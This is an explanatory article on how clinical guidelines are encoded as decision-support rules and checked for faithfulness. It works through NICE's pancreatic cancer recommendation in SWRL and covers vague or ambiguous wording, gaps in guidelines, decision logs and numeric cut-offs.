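# Checking that rule-based clinical decision support matches the medical guidelines it encodes

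## From a written guideline to computer rules, and what counts as faithful

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations for the care of patients with a given condition. Expert committees weigh the research and then write guidelines in prose for clinicians. Clinical decision support is software that advises or warns a clinician about a particular patient, usually inside the electronic record. For example, it may remind the clinician that a blood test is due or warn that two drugs interact. Much of this software runs on rules written by hand. A rule gives a certain recommendation if a patient meets certain conditions. The person or team that turns a guideline into rules is the encoder.

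Guideline authors write for readers with medical training, who fill in whatever a sentence leaves out. A computer only compares values in a record with conditions, so the encoder has to supply the missing detail and can change the meaning in doing so. *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge* (Scott, Heigl and colleagues, 2023) describes how software suppliers in the UK each repeat this work separately, with uneven results. The paper links the duplication to preventable errors and cites a 2016 BMJ report that a computer error may have led to wrong prescriptions of statins, which lower cholesterol, for thousands of patients.

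### What a recommendation contains

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the public body that writes clinical guidance for England. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), which the institute last updated in April 2026, helps general practitioners (GPs) decide whom to test or refer. Its recommendation 1.2.5 concerns pancreatic cancer, and it will serve as the running example. NICE advises clinicians to think about an urgent CT scan for people of 60 or over who have lost weight and also have at least one of seven findings. Broken into its parts, the recommendation looks like this:

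| Part | Wording in recommendation 1.2.5 |
|---|---|
| Strength | "Consider" |
| Action | "an urgent, direct access CT scan" |
| Fallback | "an urgent, direct access ultrasound scan if CT is not available" |
| Purpose | "to assess for pancreatic cancer" |
| Population | "people aged 60 and over" |
| Conditions | weight loss, plus any one of: diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation, new-onset diabetes |
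| Exceptions | none stated |

NICE uses fixed wording to mark how strong a recommendation is, and "consider", the first word here, is weaker than "offer" or "refer". The recommendation just before this one, for people of 40 or over with jaundice, uses "refer", so an encoder who turns both into the same kind of alert has changed the advice.

Recommendation 1.2.5 has no exceptions, but exceptions are common elsewhere in the same document. For example, NICE recommends that GPs offer a stool test to several groups of adults with bowel symptoms before deciding on referral, but exempts people with a rectal mass. A general reservation also applies to every recommendation, which is that clinicians remain responsible for making decisions that suit the individual patient.

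A rule needs all of these parts and several more. According to *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*, software has to work with both the meaning of the words and their logic, that is, which words identify the patients and which describe what to do. The wording must therefore be complete and unambiguous. The rule must also specify when to run, where to find each fact in the record, and how to present the advice to the clinician. Recommendation 1.2.5 includes none of these three details, and a GP reading it doesn't need them.

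### The steps of translation

*Bridging the guideline implementation gap* (Shiffman and colleagues, 2004) describes a series of steps that first turn the guideline's text into a computable format and then fit the result into clinical work. More recent methods follow the same basic sequence but name the steps differently. In *Methodology*, from HL7, the organisation behind the main standards for exchanging health data, the steps are Select, Represent, Translate, Validate and Package. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, from a project on patients with several long-term conditions, goes from flowcharts to human-readable rules, then clinical concepts, and finally the advice cards that appear on a clinician's screen.

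**Choosing the recommendations.** HL7 asks the team to decide on the recommendation, audience, care setting and supporting evidence before anyone writes logic. Some sentences drop out at this point because they do not concern an individual patient. In *Suspected cancer*, for example, NICE asks for local arrangements to follow up people who miss appointments, and a rule that checks one patient's record can't express that. The NICE computable guidance project, which Scott and colleagues report on, started from the guideline on type 2 diabetes in adults, kept the parts on glucose and medication, and narrowed its worked example to a single event, the first diabetes-related prescription.

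The encoder marks up the guideline text by labeling each passage with its role. Shiffman and colleagues used the Guideline Elements Model, a fixed set of labels for the contents of a guideline document. *A Computer-Interpretable Guideline for COVID-19* splits the prose into small blocks, with conditions on the left and the resulting actions on the right, then lists the individual terms in a separate table. Medical specialists reviewed both the blocks and the table.

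Marking up a single sentence can lose information that sits elsewhere in the document. The charity Pancreatic Cancer Action's guide for GPs reproduces an older wording of 1.2.5 that includes the two-week time limit. The current text has the limit in a glossary instead, where NICE defines "urgent" as before two weeks. An encoder who marks up only 1.2.5 today therefore captures the word "urgent" without its deadline. The glossary also defines "direct access" to mean that primary care keeps clinical responsibility for the test throughout, including acting on the result.

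**Defining the terms.** The NICE project sorted the diabetes guideline's terms into three groups. Some, such as stable and unstable diabetes, had known parameters and could be coded directly. Others needed a clinician to add a definition. The rest had to be left to the clinician, such as the advice to investigate unexplained discrepancies between HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over recent months) and other glucose readings. In the pancreatic recommendation, "60 and over" can be coded directly and "urgent" is defined in the glossary. The recommendation doesn't define "weight loss" or "new-onset", so somebody has to.

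**Writing the logic.** The encoder now states which combinations of facts lead to which advice. The NICE project did this in tables with columns for inputs, output, action and annotations. One row takes two successive HbA1c results above 6.5% and leads to a prescription of metformin, the usual first diabetes drug, "unless contraindicated". The annotation beside it notes that a further rule could define what a contraindication is. For the running example the logic comes out as:

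```
IF    the patient's age is 60 or more
AND   the patient has weight loss
AND   the patient has at least one of:
        diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea,
        vomiting, constipation, new-onset diabetes
THEN  consider an urgent, direct access CT scan
        for pancreatic cancer
      (if CT is not available: an urgent, direct access
        ultrasound scan)
```

NICE recommendation 1.2.5 advises considering a CT scan if a patient meets the criteria, but it doesn't restrict scans to those patients. An audit template from the Royal College of Radiologists uses the converse, with a target that all CT scans GPs have already ordered should meet the same criteria. That is a reasonable thing for an audit to measure, but if software used this recommendation to block a scan for a 58-year-old whose condition worried the GP, it would be enforcing a rule that NICE never made.

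**Linking the logic to the record.** Each condition needs a data source. The NICE project's tables separate what the record already holds from what the prescriber must find out. An HbA1c result will usually be in the record, whereas the prescriber has to ask whether the patient is planning a pregnancy. For the pancreatic rule, age can be calculated from the date of birth. Back pain is harder to identify, since a GP may have recorded it as free text, or the patient may not have mentioned it.

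**Placing the advice in the clinician's work.** Participants in the NICE project judged that prescribers would apply the diabetes guidance most rigorously when starting a prescription and when reviewing the patient's diabetes, and they built their decision support around the prescription. The pancreatic rule needs a similar choice, since it could run when the GP enters a symptom or overnight across the whole practice list, and the clinician would see the advice in very different circumstances. The wording on the screen also matters, because a card that reads "Order urgent CT" turns the guideline's "consider" into an instruction even if the logic is unchanged.

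Teams rarely complete the steps in a single pass. HL7 expects them to revisit earlier decisions when testing turns up a problem, and asks them to record each decision, the reason for it and who made it.

### The example in SWRL

The if-then version above is still English. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) is a notation for if-then rules over an ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. El-Sappagh, Kwak and colleagues (2018), in *DMTO*, used it at some scale. Their ontology of diabetes treatment has more than 10,700 classes (concepts such as "drug" or "patient") and 214 SWRL rules, which they drew from guidelines, published research and expert advice. Every rule has the form

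A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ → B

where the commas mean "and". The part before the arrow is the antecedent, the part after it the consequent, and each A is an atom, a single elementary statement. An atom can place something in a class, as in Patient(?p), or relate two things, as in hasFinding(?p, ?f). It can also call a built-in function, for example to compare two numbers. Names with a question mark are variables. If every atom in the antecedent is true, the consequent must be true as well.

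With class and relation names invented for the purpose, the pancreatic recommendation for a patient with nausea becomes:

```
Patient(?p), hasAge(?p, ?a), greaterThanOrEqual(?a, 60),
hasFinding(?p, ?w), WeightLoss(?w),
hasFinding(?p, ?f), Nausea(?f)
   → hasAdvice(?p, considerUrgentCT)
```

The rule means that if a patient is at least 60 and has both weight loss and nausea, the patient gets the advice to consider an urgent CT scan.

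This rule covers one of the seven findings. A basic SWRL antecedent is a conjunction of atoms, with no "or", so adding the other six findings to it would require a patient to have all seven. The encoder therefore writes seven rules that differ only in the last atom of the antecedent. Together they keep the original meaning, because "if P or Q, then R" is logically the same as "if P then R" together with "if Q then R". A patient with both nausea and back pain triggers two of the rules, and both yield the same fact.

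Alternatively, the encoder can move the "or" into the ontology by defining a union class, written with the symbol ⊔:

```
QualifyingFinding ≡ Diarrhoea ⊔ BackPain ⊔ AbdominalPain ⊔ Nausea
                    ⊔ Vomiting ⊔ Constipation ⊔ NewOnsetDiabetes
```

El-Sappagh and colleagues define classes this way. Their "drug" class, for example, is the union of four narrower classes. One rule ending in QualifyingFinding(?f) now replaces seven, because a reasoner (the program that draws conclusions from the ontology and the rules) automatically places any case of nausea in the larger class.

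Each version has a drawback for whoever checks it later. With seven rules, a reviewer can check each one separately against the NICE text, but changing the age limit takes seven edits, and missing one could leave patients with constipation on a different limit from patients with diarrhoea. The union class needs only one edit to change the age limit, but a reviewer who reads only the rule won't see the list of findings.

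The ultrasound fallback is harder to encode. Whether CT is available depends on the local service, and the rule above has no atom for it. Basic SWRL also has no "not", so the encoder needs a positive statement in the data that CT is unavailable at this practice. Ultrasound then takes another seven rules, or one more with the union class, and the CT rules need a matching condition to prevent both pieces of advice from appearing together. Many encoders would be tempted to put the fallback in the text of the advice and leave the choice to the GP, which is arguably closer to the original guideline.

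SWRL is one of several notations for encoding guidelines. Arden Syntax, which Pryor and Hripcsak described in 1993, is a rule-based language in which each module holds the logic for a single medical decision. PROforma, from Fox and colleagues in 1997, is a logic-based language in which the encoder describes care as a set of tasks such as decisions, plans and actions. HL7 describes Clinical Quality Language as a format for clinical logic that authors can read and computers can process. SWRL is more closely tied to an ontology than these languages are, so a rule about a broad concept applies to all the narrower concepts beneath it. With any of the four, the encoder still has to decide what "weight loss" means.

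Scott and colleagues place such forms on a four-level scale adapted from Boxwala and colleagues. Level 1 is narrative, such as the NICE recommendation itself. Level 2 is tagged fragments and structured natural language, such as the table and the if-then version. Level 3 is a computable specification in a formal notation, and level 4 is code that runs in a record system. A translation error can occur at any step from one level to the next.

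### What faithful means

An encoding is faithful if its rules give the intended advice for every patient the guideline covers, and give no advice, or state that there is none, where the guideline has none. Formally, let G(p) be the intended advice for patient p, with "no advice" as a possible value, and let R(p) be the output of the rules. The encoding is faithful if R(p) = G(p) for every patient p in its scope. An encoding can fail by giving no advice to a patient who should get some, giving advice where none was intended, or giving the wrong advice, such as "offer" instead of "consider", or a CT scan without the deadline.

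Each rule's scope also needs to be stated. Recommendation 1.2.5 does not cover a woman of 72 with weight loss and no other finding, so a faithful encoding of it produces no advice for her. But in another recommendation in the same guideline, NICE asks clinicians to offer urgent investigation or referral to people of 60 and over with unexplained weight loss above a stated amount. A GP who took the lack of output to mean that NICE had no advice for this woman could be badly misled, even though the rule was correct.

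The awkward word in the definition is "intends". Nobody can look up G(p) in a table. The encoder has the text, the glossary, the committee's published reasons and sometimes the committee members themselves, and has to infer the rest. Partly for this reason, the NICE project set demands on the process of encoding as well as on the result. It ran from a first workshop in November 2022, with eighteen participants, to a second in March 2023, with unpaid volunteers from software companies, medical publishers, universities and clinical practice. Scott and colleagues name three properties to aim for:

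- *Fidelity* is how faithful the product is to the guideline narrative. The test is whether the encoder has represented it correctly, missed something, or brought in extra material without explanation.
- *Traceability* is the ability to show how each element of the narrative appears in the product, and which part of the narrative each element of the product comes from.
- *Consistency* means that a supplier translates guidelines in a standard way across topics, and that the resulting logic agrees safely with other products' versions of the same text.

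Scott and colleagues judge fidelity by comparing a product with a text, while the definition above compares the software's advice with the guideline's, patient by patient. The two approaches usually agree, but they can differ when an encoder has to add something, such as a percentage for weight loss. Scott and colleagues would accept the addition if the encoder explains it. Under the definition above, an explained percentage can still be wrong, and the encoding is then unfaithful for every patient who falls between the encoder's figure and the committee's. Traceability allows a reviewer to find the figure and dispute it.

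The project's participants began with executable standards but fell back on a logical model that does not depend on any particular technology. They used the World Health Organization's Digital Adaptation Kit for this model, a template for specifying users, data and decision logic. They judged that NICE's one-page visual summary of diabetes medicines was closer to a picture of how clinicians think than to a strict logical flow. They also warn against assuming that every guideline can be modelled with high fidelity.

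Fidelity is easy to confuse with three other virtues, and a system can have any of them without the rest.

**Whether the guideline is right.** Software is faithful to a particular version of a guideline, and that version may be wrong. In April 2025 NICE changed its recommendations on blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. NICE's *April 2025 exceptional surveillance of suspected cancer* (2025) records the decision to add two tests to the initial set. In January 2026 NICE removed what its update notes call "an incorrect recommendation" on blood tests for myeloma. Any software that had encoded that recommendation exactly had been faithful to bad advice, and on the day of the removal it stopped matching the current guideline, though its code had not changed.

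**Whether the software runs as programmed.** A local NHS referral page, *Suspected pancreatic cancer*, lists patients "over 60" with weight loss and any of five symptoms, which do not include diarrhoea or constipation. The page is not presented as a copy of the NICE criteria. A programmer could build an alert from it, test the alert thoroughly and find no bugs, but the alert would still depart from NICE for every patient who is exactly 60 and for everyone whose only symptom besides weight loss is constipation. A system with good rules can also give wrong answers. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026), a language model encoded the rules, and most wrong outputs came from missing or surplus patient facts.

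Software can follow a guideline without improving patients' outcomes. If a practice has no access to CT, for example, the software may faithfully suggest an ultrasound scan. West Hampshire CCG's *Supplementary information re Direct Access CT scan pilot for Pancreatic Cancer* (2022), from a local NHS commissioning body, reports that ultrasound's sensitivity for this cancer ranges from 50 to 80% across studies and depends on the operator's experience, the patient's build and bowel gas. Of 100 people with the disease, the scan would therefore miss 20 to 50, some of whom might feel reassured by the result. NICE lists suspected pancreatic cancer among its priorities for research on the accuracy of primary care tests. Conversely, a rule that wrongly started at age 55 might find a few cancers sooner but lead to many more scans, and only a study of patients could show whether the earlier diagnoses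 justified the extra scans.

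## Gaps and vague wording that the encoder has to settle

An encoder can reproduce a guideline's intended advice only if the text makes the intention clear, and often it doesn't. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* (Trafton, Martins and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team in the US Veterans Affairs health system turned a guideline on opioids for chronic pain into ATHENA-Opioid Therapy, software that advises primary care doctors when they open a patient's record. The guideline includes the sentence "long-acting agents are effective for continuous, chronic pain". Most doctors would read this without stopping, but the team couldn't encode it as written because it doesn't specify which drugs are long-acting or define continuous, chronic pain.

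### Vague, ambiguous or incomplete

"Chronic" is vague, meaning that it has no sharp limit and some patients neither clearly fit it nor clearly fall outside it. Pain that has lasted ten years is chronic and pain that began yesterday isn't, but there is no particular day on which pain becomes chronic. "Continuous" is vague too. If a patient's pain lifts for an hour most evenings, a doctor could know everything about that pain and still be unsure whether to call it continuous.

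A sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more readings, each of which may be precise. "Long-acting agents" could mean only drugs that the body clears slowly, such as methadone, or it could also include morphine in a slow-release tablet. "Are effective for" could be a factual statement about the drugs or a recommendation to prefer them to short-acting ones. The encoder's choice of reading will change the advice some patients get.

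A guideline is incomplete if it gives no advice for some of the patients it is meant to cover. The opioid sentence covers continuous pain and leaves out people whose chronic pain comes and goes. Another sentence may cover them, so the encoder has to look for gaps across the whole document, which is hard to do by reading. In *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of 47 studies, Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) report that logical checks found gaps that human reviewers had missed.

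These faults need different remedies because the guideline's authors did not always have an answer in mind. Someone who wrote an ambiguous sentence usually meant one reading and can tell the encoder which. Someone who used a vague term may be as unsure about borderline patients as everyone else. If the guideline is incomplete, its author may never have thought about the patient in question. Let G(p) again be the intended advice for patient p. Under ambiguity, G(p) exists but the encoder doesn't know it. Under vagueness, G(p) is definite except for patients near the limit. For a patient the guideline leaves out, G(p) is "no advice".

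A phrase can be both vague and ambiguous. In NICE's pancreatic recommendation (1.2.5), "weight loss" is vague about the amount and ambiguous about the cause. Elsewhere in the same guideline, NICE writes "unexplained weight loss". An encoder could conclude that weight loss from dieting counts in 1.2.5, or that the committee meant "unexplained" there too and didn't repeat it.

### How much guideline wording leaves open

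Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of clarity of the STOPP/START criteria for clinical applicability in prescribing*, measured the problem sentence by sentence. STOPP/START is a checklist for prescribing to older people, which 19 experts from 13 European countries agreed on. It has 80 criteria on drugs to avoid or stop (STOPP) and 34 on drugs that a patient may be missing (START). The study split each criterion into an action, a condition and an explanation. Two appraisers, one training in geriatrics and one in hospital pharmacy, marked each part from 1 to 7 for how clear it would be to a junior doctor or pharmacist. They then turned the two marks into a percentage:

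clarity = (sum of the two marks − 2) / (14 − 2)

Two marks of 1 give a score of 0%, two of 5 give 67%, and two of 7 give 100%. The STOPP criteria averaged 64% for actions, 60% for conditions and 69% for explanations. The START criteria averaged 60% for actions and 57% for conditions, and none had an explanation. Only 17 of the 114 criteria scored above 67.7% on every part they contained.

Some of the study's examples, sorted by the definitions above, show what an encoder would have to settle:

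| Wording in STOPP/START | Fault | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Anticholinergics" (drugs that block the messenger chemical acetylcholine) | Vague | Which drugs belong, since published lists differ |
| Any drug "beyond the recommended duration" | Incomplete | The duration for each drug |
| "Heart failure" | Ambiguous | Which of two types, which cardiology guidelines treat differently |
| Folic acid for "patients taking methotrexate" | Ambiguous | Whether it includes high-dose treatment, when only the low weekly dose calls for folic acid |
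| "Falls", which appears only in the title of section K | Ambiguous | Whether the patient must already have fallen |

The last row would make the largest difference in a ward. Section K includes neuroleptics, which doctors use mainly for psychosis. If "falls" in the section title is a condition, the software flags an older patient on a neuroleptic only after a fall, and the encoder still has to decide how many falls count and how recent they must be. If the title only explains the danger, the software flags every older patient on the drug. The appraisers gave this condition 0%.

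The percentages rest on the judgement of two people who had worked on the same trial. A third appraiser stepped in for the 44 of 305 scores where their marks differed by more than a point. The ratings also concern how clear the wording is to human readers. A junior doctor who is unsure what "severe" means can look at the patient or ask a colleague, so wording that is clear enough for that doctor may still be unusable in a program. Sallevelt and colleagues report that experts from several disciplines needed repeated rounds of discussion before software could use the criteria. The experts who wrote STOPP/START set out to be explicit, so guidelines in ordinary prose probably leave more open. Conditions that depend on a laboratory result scored best, with 9 of the 13 in STOPP scoring high.

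Counting encoders' decisions also shows how much they have to settle. *Automating Guidelines for Clinical Decision Support* (2017) reports on a project that encoded guidelines for five common chronic conditions in the ATHENA system and connected them to an existing clinical dashboard. The team logged 119 major decisions, about 24 per condition, under the thirteen translation steps that Shiffman and colleagues had set out, and added eight categories for decisions the steps didn't cover. Some of these decisions presumably concerned the dashboard and the record system, so 119 is too high as a count of how often the team had to interpret the text, but it also leaves out any decisions the team didn't notice making. The opioid team's encoders and clinical experts met about thirty times in nine months over a single guideline, which also suggests that encoders have a lot to decide.

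The French ASTI project measured how often a guideline gave no advice. ASTI is decision support for primary care, and its rules on high blood pressure come from French guidelines. A patient profile is one combination of the facts that the rules take into account, such as a patient's other diseases and current drugs. In *Using Knowledge Modelling to Measure How Clinical Practice Could Actually Be Evidence-Based*, Séroussi, Bouaud and colleagues extracted all 44,571 theoretical profiles from ASTI's rules and identified the source of the advice for each. They called advice evidence-based if the guideline graded it A, B or C, and consensus-based if the guideline gave it on professional agreement alone. A specialist had supplied the advice where the guideline had none. The guideline covered only about 13% of the profiles, and 0.5% had evidence-based advice.

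The guideline covered a larger share of real patients than of possible profiles. Among 435 people with high blood pressure, 8.3% had an evidence-based profile and 46.9% a consensus-based one, which left 44.8% for whom the guideline had no recommendation. Coverage is higher among patients because committees write for common cases, while a list of every possible combination gives rare and typical patients equal weight. The number of profiles also depends on the encoder's choices, since adding one yes-or-no fact to the rules can double it without any change to the guideline. The share of patients is therefore a better measure of how often a doctor would see advice that comes from outside the guideline. These figures suggest that would happen for nearly half of patients, though they cover only one condition in one country.

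Fan, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth System Based on the Ontology Design of a Diabetes Management Pathway*, traced the origin of the 192 SWRL rules in their Chinese system for managing type 2 diabetes. Of these, 83 came from guidelines, 44 from the experience of clinical experts alone, and 65 from both, so experts contributed to 109 rules, or 57%. All 45 rules on medication and all 10 on diagnosis came from guidelines. The 44 rules from experts alone included all 18 that assign patients to levels of follow-up, all 15 that alert a doctor to abnormal home readings, and 11 on assessing risk.

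Fan and colleagues explain that guidelines lack clear provisions on how doctor and patient should interact between visits. So a guideline can cover drugs thoroughly and still leave the encoder to invent much of a working system. The rule counts need some caution, because an encoder can write the same logic as one rule or seven, as the pancreatic example showed, and that choice would change the percentages.

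### Filling a gap or leaving it

On a strict view, an encoder who fills a gap in the guideline is unfaithful to it, even if the addition is sensible. The product carries the guideline's name, so the doctor has no reason to suspect that the advice came from a specialist the encoder consulted. The guideline committee may have left the subject out because the evidence was poor. Two suppliers may also fill the same gap differently, so that patients with identical records get different advice at neighbouring practices.

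The source of an addition to a guideline matters more when the person who made it has a commercial interest. *Analytical validation of Exandra* describes a diabetes system with what its builders call an exhaustive set of rules, which gives a treatment recommendation for every combination of patient parameters. The builders drew on Diabetes Canada's guideline chapters and several secondary sources. The medical experts who gathered this material, and another who approved it, worked for Boehringer Ingelheim, which sells diabetes drugs. If the guideline had gaps like those in the French one, someone filled them, and a doctor choosing between two drugs would want to know who did.

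The main argument against the strict view is that doctors can misread a lack of advice. Software that kept to the French guideline would have given no advice for 195 of the 435 patients, and their doctors might have taken this to mean that all was well. The opioid team faced a similar problem when it initially excluded everyone with a cancer diagnosis because its guideline dealt with non-cancer pain. Guideline authors objected that people with cancer can also have unrelated back pain. The team then included these patients, with a warning that the advice may not be appropriate if the cancer is causing the pain.

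The strict view also fails for vague words, which the encoder can't leave unresolved. A condition such as "chronic pain" has to be true or false for a given patient before the rule can fire. If the encoder doesn't define "chronic", the result depends on whichever codes the clinic's doctors use for long-lasting pain.

The objection to filling gaps applies to incomplete guidelines, and even there the encoder can do better than leave the gap blank or invent a recommendation. The software can tell the doctor that the guideline has no recommendation for this patient, then show a specialist's suggestion under its own label. This meets the definition of a faithful encoding because the doctor knows what the guideline leaves out. *Longitudinal ASCVD Risk Assessment Tool for Updated 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (Ricciardelli, Sebastian and Teich, 2017) describes a similar design for the US Agency for Healthcare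 Research and Quality. The tool estimates a person's risk of disease from narrowed arteries, using equations validated in white and African American people. For everyone else it still calculates the score, but adds a notice that the figure may need adjusting. Such labels protect patients only if doctors read them, and people tend to remember a number on a screen better than the caveat beside it.

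### Wording that is vague on purpose

Trafton and colleagues concluded that certain passages of the opioid guideline were deliberately vague, because patients on opioids differ enormously, the evidence behind many criteria was thin, and the treatment was controversial. Where a guideline is deliberately vague, G(p) does have a value, namely "the clinician decides". An encoder who replaces the vague wording with a sharp definition changes the advice, even if the definition is a good one.

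The encoder decides what counts as chronic once, for all patients, without meeting any of them. A doctor who follows the guideline must also decide this, but does so for one patient at a time, after talking to that patient, and can decide differently for the next.

The opioid team found that careful wording of the advice was the only direct way to express deliberate vagueness in an algorithm. For example, the experts had no agreed criteria for when an opioid trial has failed and the drug should be stopped. The team therefore had the software always list stopping as an option and explain in detail how to do it, leaving the doctor to decide when. After the guideline's authors reviewed the rules, the team extended this approach to the whole system. The first version had displayed a single best guess, such as raising the dose by a set amount. The redesigned version shows every option (start,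 increase, decrease, switch, stop) with dosing instructions and the reasons for and against each. It leaves more decisions to the doctor, which in this case brings it closer to the guideline.

An encoder has trouble telling deliberate vagueness from careless drafting because the two look the same on the page. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta and Kastner, 2021) asks guideline authors to acknowledge deliberate vagueness and give the reason for it. Its example is a recommendation that "infrequent" self-testing is appropriate for people with type 2 diabetes whose drugs don't cause low blood sugar. The improved version recommends testing once or twice a week, with a footnote explaining that the evidence didn't support any particular frequency, so the panel reached it by consensus. Replacing the vague word with a number and noting its source is ideal for an encoder,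 but it changes the advice if the panel wanted to leave the frequency to the doctor.

Sallevelt and colleagues raise a related worry that increasingly specific recommendations might displace a doctor's judgement. They answer that guidelines never aim to replace judgement entirely, and that explaining the reason for a recommendation helps a doctor see when it doesn't suit the patient. By that reasoning, making the checklist exact would do the most harm in START, which has no explanations.

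Sometimes a guideline's authors had no shared intention. The opioid guideline's authors did not agree on every recommendation, and a committee that can't agree may choose a vague phrase because each member can accept it. Asking each member then produces several values of G(p), and the encoder can probably do no more than show the doctor the options.

### Recording each decision

Encoders can't avoid adding decisions, so they need to record them. *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, an HL7 guide, lists questions that a narrative recommendation often leaves open: which patients it covers, which data identify them, how to handle missing information and what action to propose. The guide aims to make the answers explicit and keep them tied to the source text. HL7 also asks teams to carry the clinical interpretation through every later step, so that whoever writes the code sees it along with the rule.

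Ricciardelli and colleagues published a log of such entries with their risk tool. The source text mentions "treatment for hypertension" without defining it. The log defines it as an active prescription for a blood pressure drug together with a diagnosis of hypertension, because doctors also prescribe several of these drugs for other conditions. Someone who takes a beta blocker for migraine therefore doesn't count. Neither does a patient with high blood pressure whose doctor never entered the diagnosis, and a reviewer can spot that problem from the entry without opening the code. Another entry covers how far back to look for an earlier risk score. The source gives a range of four to six years, and the log lets each clinic choose within it.

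For the pancreatic recommendation, a log might begin like this:

| Wording in 1.2.5 | What it leaves open | Possible decision | Source to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weight loss" | Whether dieting counts | Leave out weight loss that the patient intended | "Unexplained" elsewhere in the NICE guideline; encoder's inference |
| "New-onset diabetes" | How long diabetes stays new | A fixed period from the first diagnosis | Named clinical adviser; no period in the recommendation |
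| "Back pain" | Whether a complaint of twenty years counts | Only pain that is new or has changed | Named clinical adviser |
| "If CT is not available" | Whether a long waiting list counts | Treat CT as unavailable if the wait exceeds two weeks | NICE's glossary entry for "urgent"; encoder's inference |

Encoders are most likely to skip the last column, but reviewers need it to judge how much to trust each line. Without it, all four decisions look equally official once they are in the code. NICE's own definition of "urgent" gives the two-week limit some support, whereas the period for diabetes rests on one adviser's opinion, so a reviewer with limited time should check the diabetes line first.

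A record of sources also helps when the guideline changes. If NICE defined "new-onset" in its next update, the encoder could find and update every rule that uses the adviser's figure. Without the record, someone would have to work out whether the old figure came from an earlier NICE text, a specialist or a programmer's guess. Trafton and colleagues wished they had started sooner. They recommend defining the software's limits, and how it should behave at those limits, at the start of the translation, and writing both down where the guideline's authors can review them.

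## Numeric cut-offs

A cut-off is the number at which a rule's condition changes from false to true. NICE's pancreatic recommendation contains a single number, the age of 60, which an encoder can copy straight from the text. In the sample log above, the adviser had to supply another, the period for which diabetes stays "new-onset". A practice that found the alert firing too often might add a third, such as a minimum weight loss in kilograms. The finished code does not show which number came from the committee, the adviser or the practice.

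### Where the number comes from

A 2013 Dutch decision rule for atrial fibrillation mixes the guideline's numbers with the developers' own. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can raise the risk of stroke fivefold. In *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2013) describe how they built the rule from the Dutch College of General Practitioners' guideline, which covered the choice between anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin. Anticoagulants cut the risk of stroke by about 60%, compared with about 20% for antiplatelet drugs, but make bleeding more likely.

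The rule first checks for reasons to avoid anticoagulants and recommends an antiplatelet drug if it finds one. For everyone else it calculates the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief stroke-like episode. It recommends an anticoagulant for a score of 2 or more and an antiplatelet drug for a lower score.

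The 2 and the 75 come from the guideline. It also mentions severe renal failure and liver failure without giving a number for either, so the developers had to choose the cut-offs. Doctors usually judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which falls as the kidneys fail. Developers could reasonably define "severe" as a GFR below 30 or below 15, since specialists use both figures to divide kidney disease into stages. For a patient with a GFR of 20 and a CHADS2 score of 4, that choice decides which of the two drugs the GP sees on the screen. Arts and colleagues urge guideline authors to keep this problem in mind, but their own article doesn't give the figures they chose, so a GP reading it can't tell which patients the choice affected.

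Local cut-offs usually exist to keep the number of alerts down. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, advised doctors in *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) to be wary of raising a patient's opioids to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day. MME converts each opioid into the amount of morphine with a similar effect. The 90 MME figure was then built into pharmacy software. CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicare, expects insurers' software to alert the pharmacist when a patient's opioids add up to 90 MME a day, and allows it to block the prescription at 200 or more (*Contract Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Part D Opioid Safety Edits*, 2026). CMS also recommends limiting these checks to patients with at least two prescribers.

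Univera Healthcare's *Formulary-Level Opioid Point of Sale (POS) Edits* describes the insurer's alert for doses from 90 to just under 200 MME a day from at least two prescribers. After a pharmacist overrides the alert, the software suppresses it for 120 days to prevent redundant alerts. The 90 MME threshold comes from a clinical guideline, the two-prescriber condition from a federal agency, and the 120-day period from the insurer. A patient who gets 150 MME a day from a single doctor does not set off the alert, although the CDC's wording made no exception for single prescribers.

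That may be a sensible trade-off, because pharmacists who see the same warning at every refill will stop reading it. But users can no longer infer the guideline's advice from the lack of an alert. An encoder can avoid this confusion by having the software work out the guideline's answer first and decide separately whether to display it. The software can then log every alert that the local filter holds back, so the insurer can see the effect of its two extra conditions.

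### The right number in the wrong rule

An encoder can copy the number correctly and still give some patients the wrong advice. The simplest mistake is writing "above" for "at or above", as the local NHS page did when it turned NICE's "60 and over" into "over 60". How much this matters depends on the scale. CHADS2 scores are always whole numbers, so "more than 1" and "2 or more" mean the same. With a blood pressure cut-off of 140, the mistake affects everyone with a reading of exactly 140, which is common because people who measure by hand tend to round to the nearest ten.

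Guideline committees have also disagreed on whether a cut-off includes the stated value. Blood pressure is written as systolic (the peak at each heartbeat) over diastolic (the low point between beats), in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* (Flacco, Minoia et al., 2026) compared 32 hypertension guidelines. In 1978 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended treatment above 140/90 and aimed for 140/90 or lower. By 1993 the WHO and the International Society of Hypertension (ISH) defined hypertension as 140/90 or more and set the target below 140/90. A patient at exactly 140/90 therefore met the 1978 target but had hypertension under the 1993 definition.

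Rounding can cause a similar error. If a guideline defines "high" as 140 or more, readings of 139, 140 and 140, which have a mean of 139.67, count as high only if the software rounds the mean before comparing it. Encoding "140 or more" as "greater than 139" is correct while the rule takes single whole-number readings, but becomes wrong if someone changes the rule to use an unrounded average.

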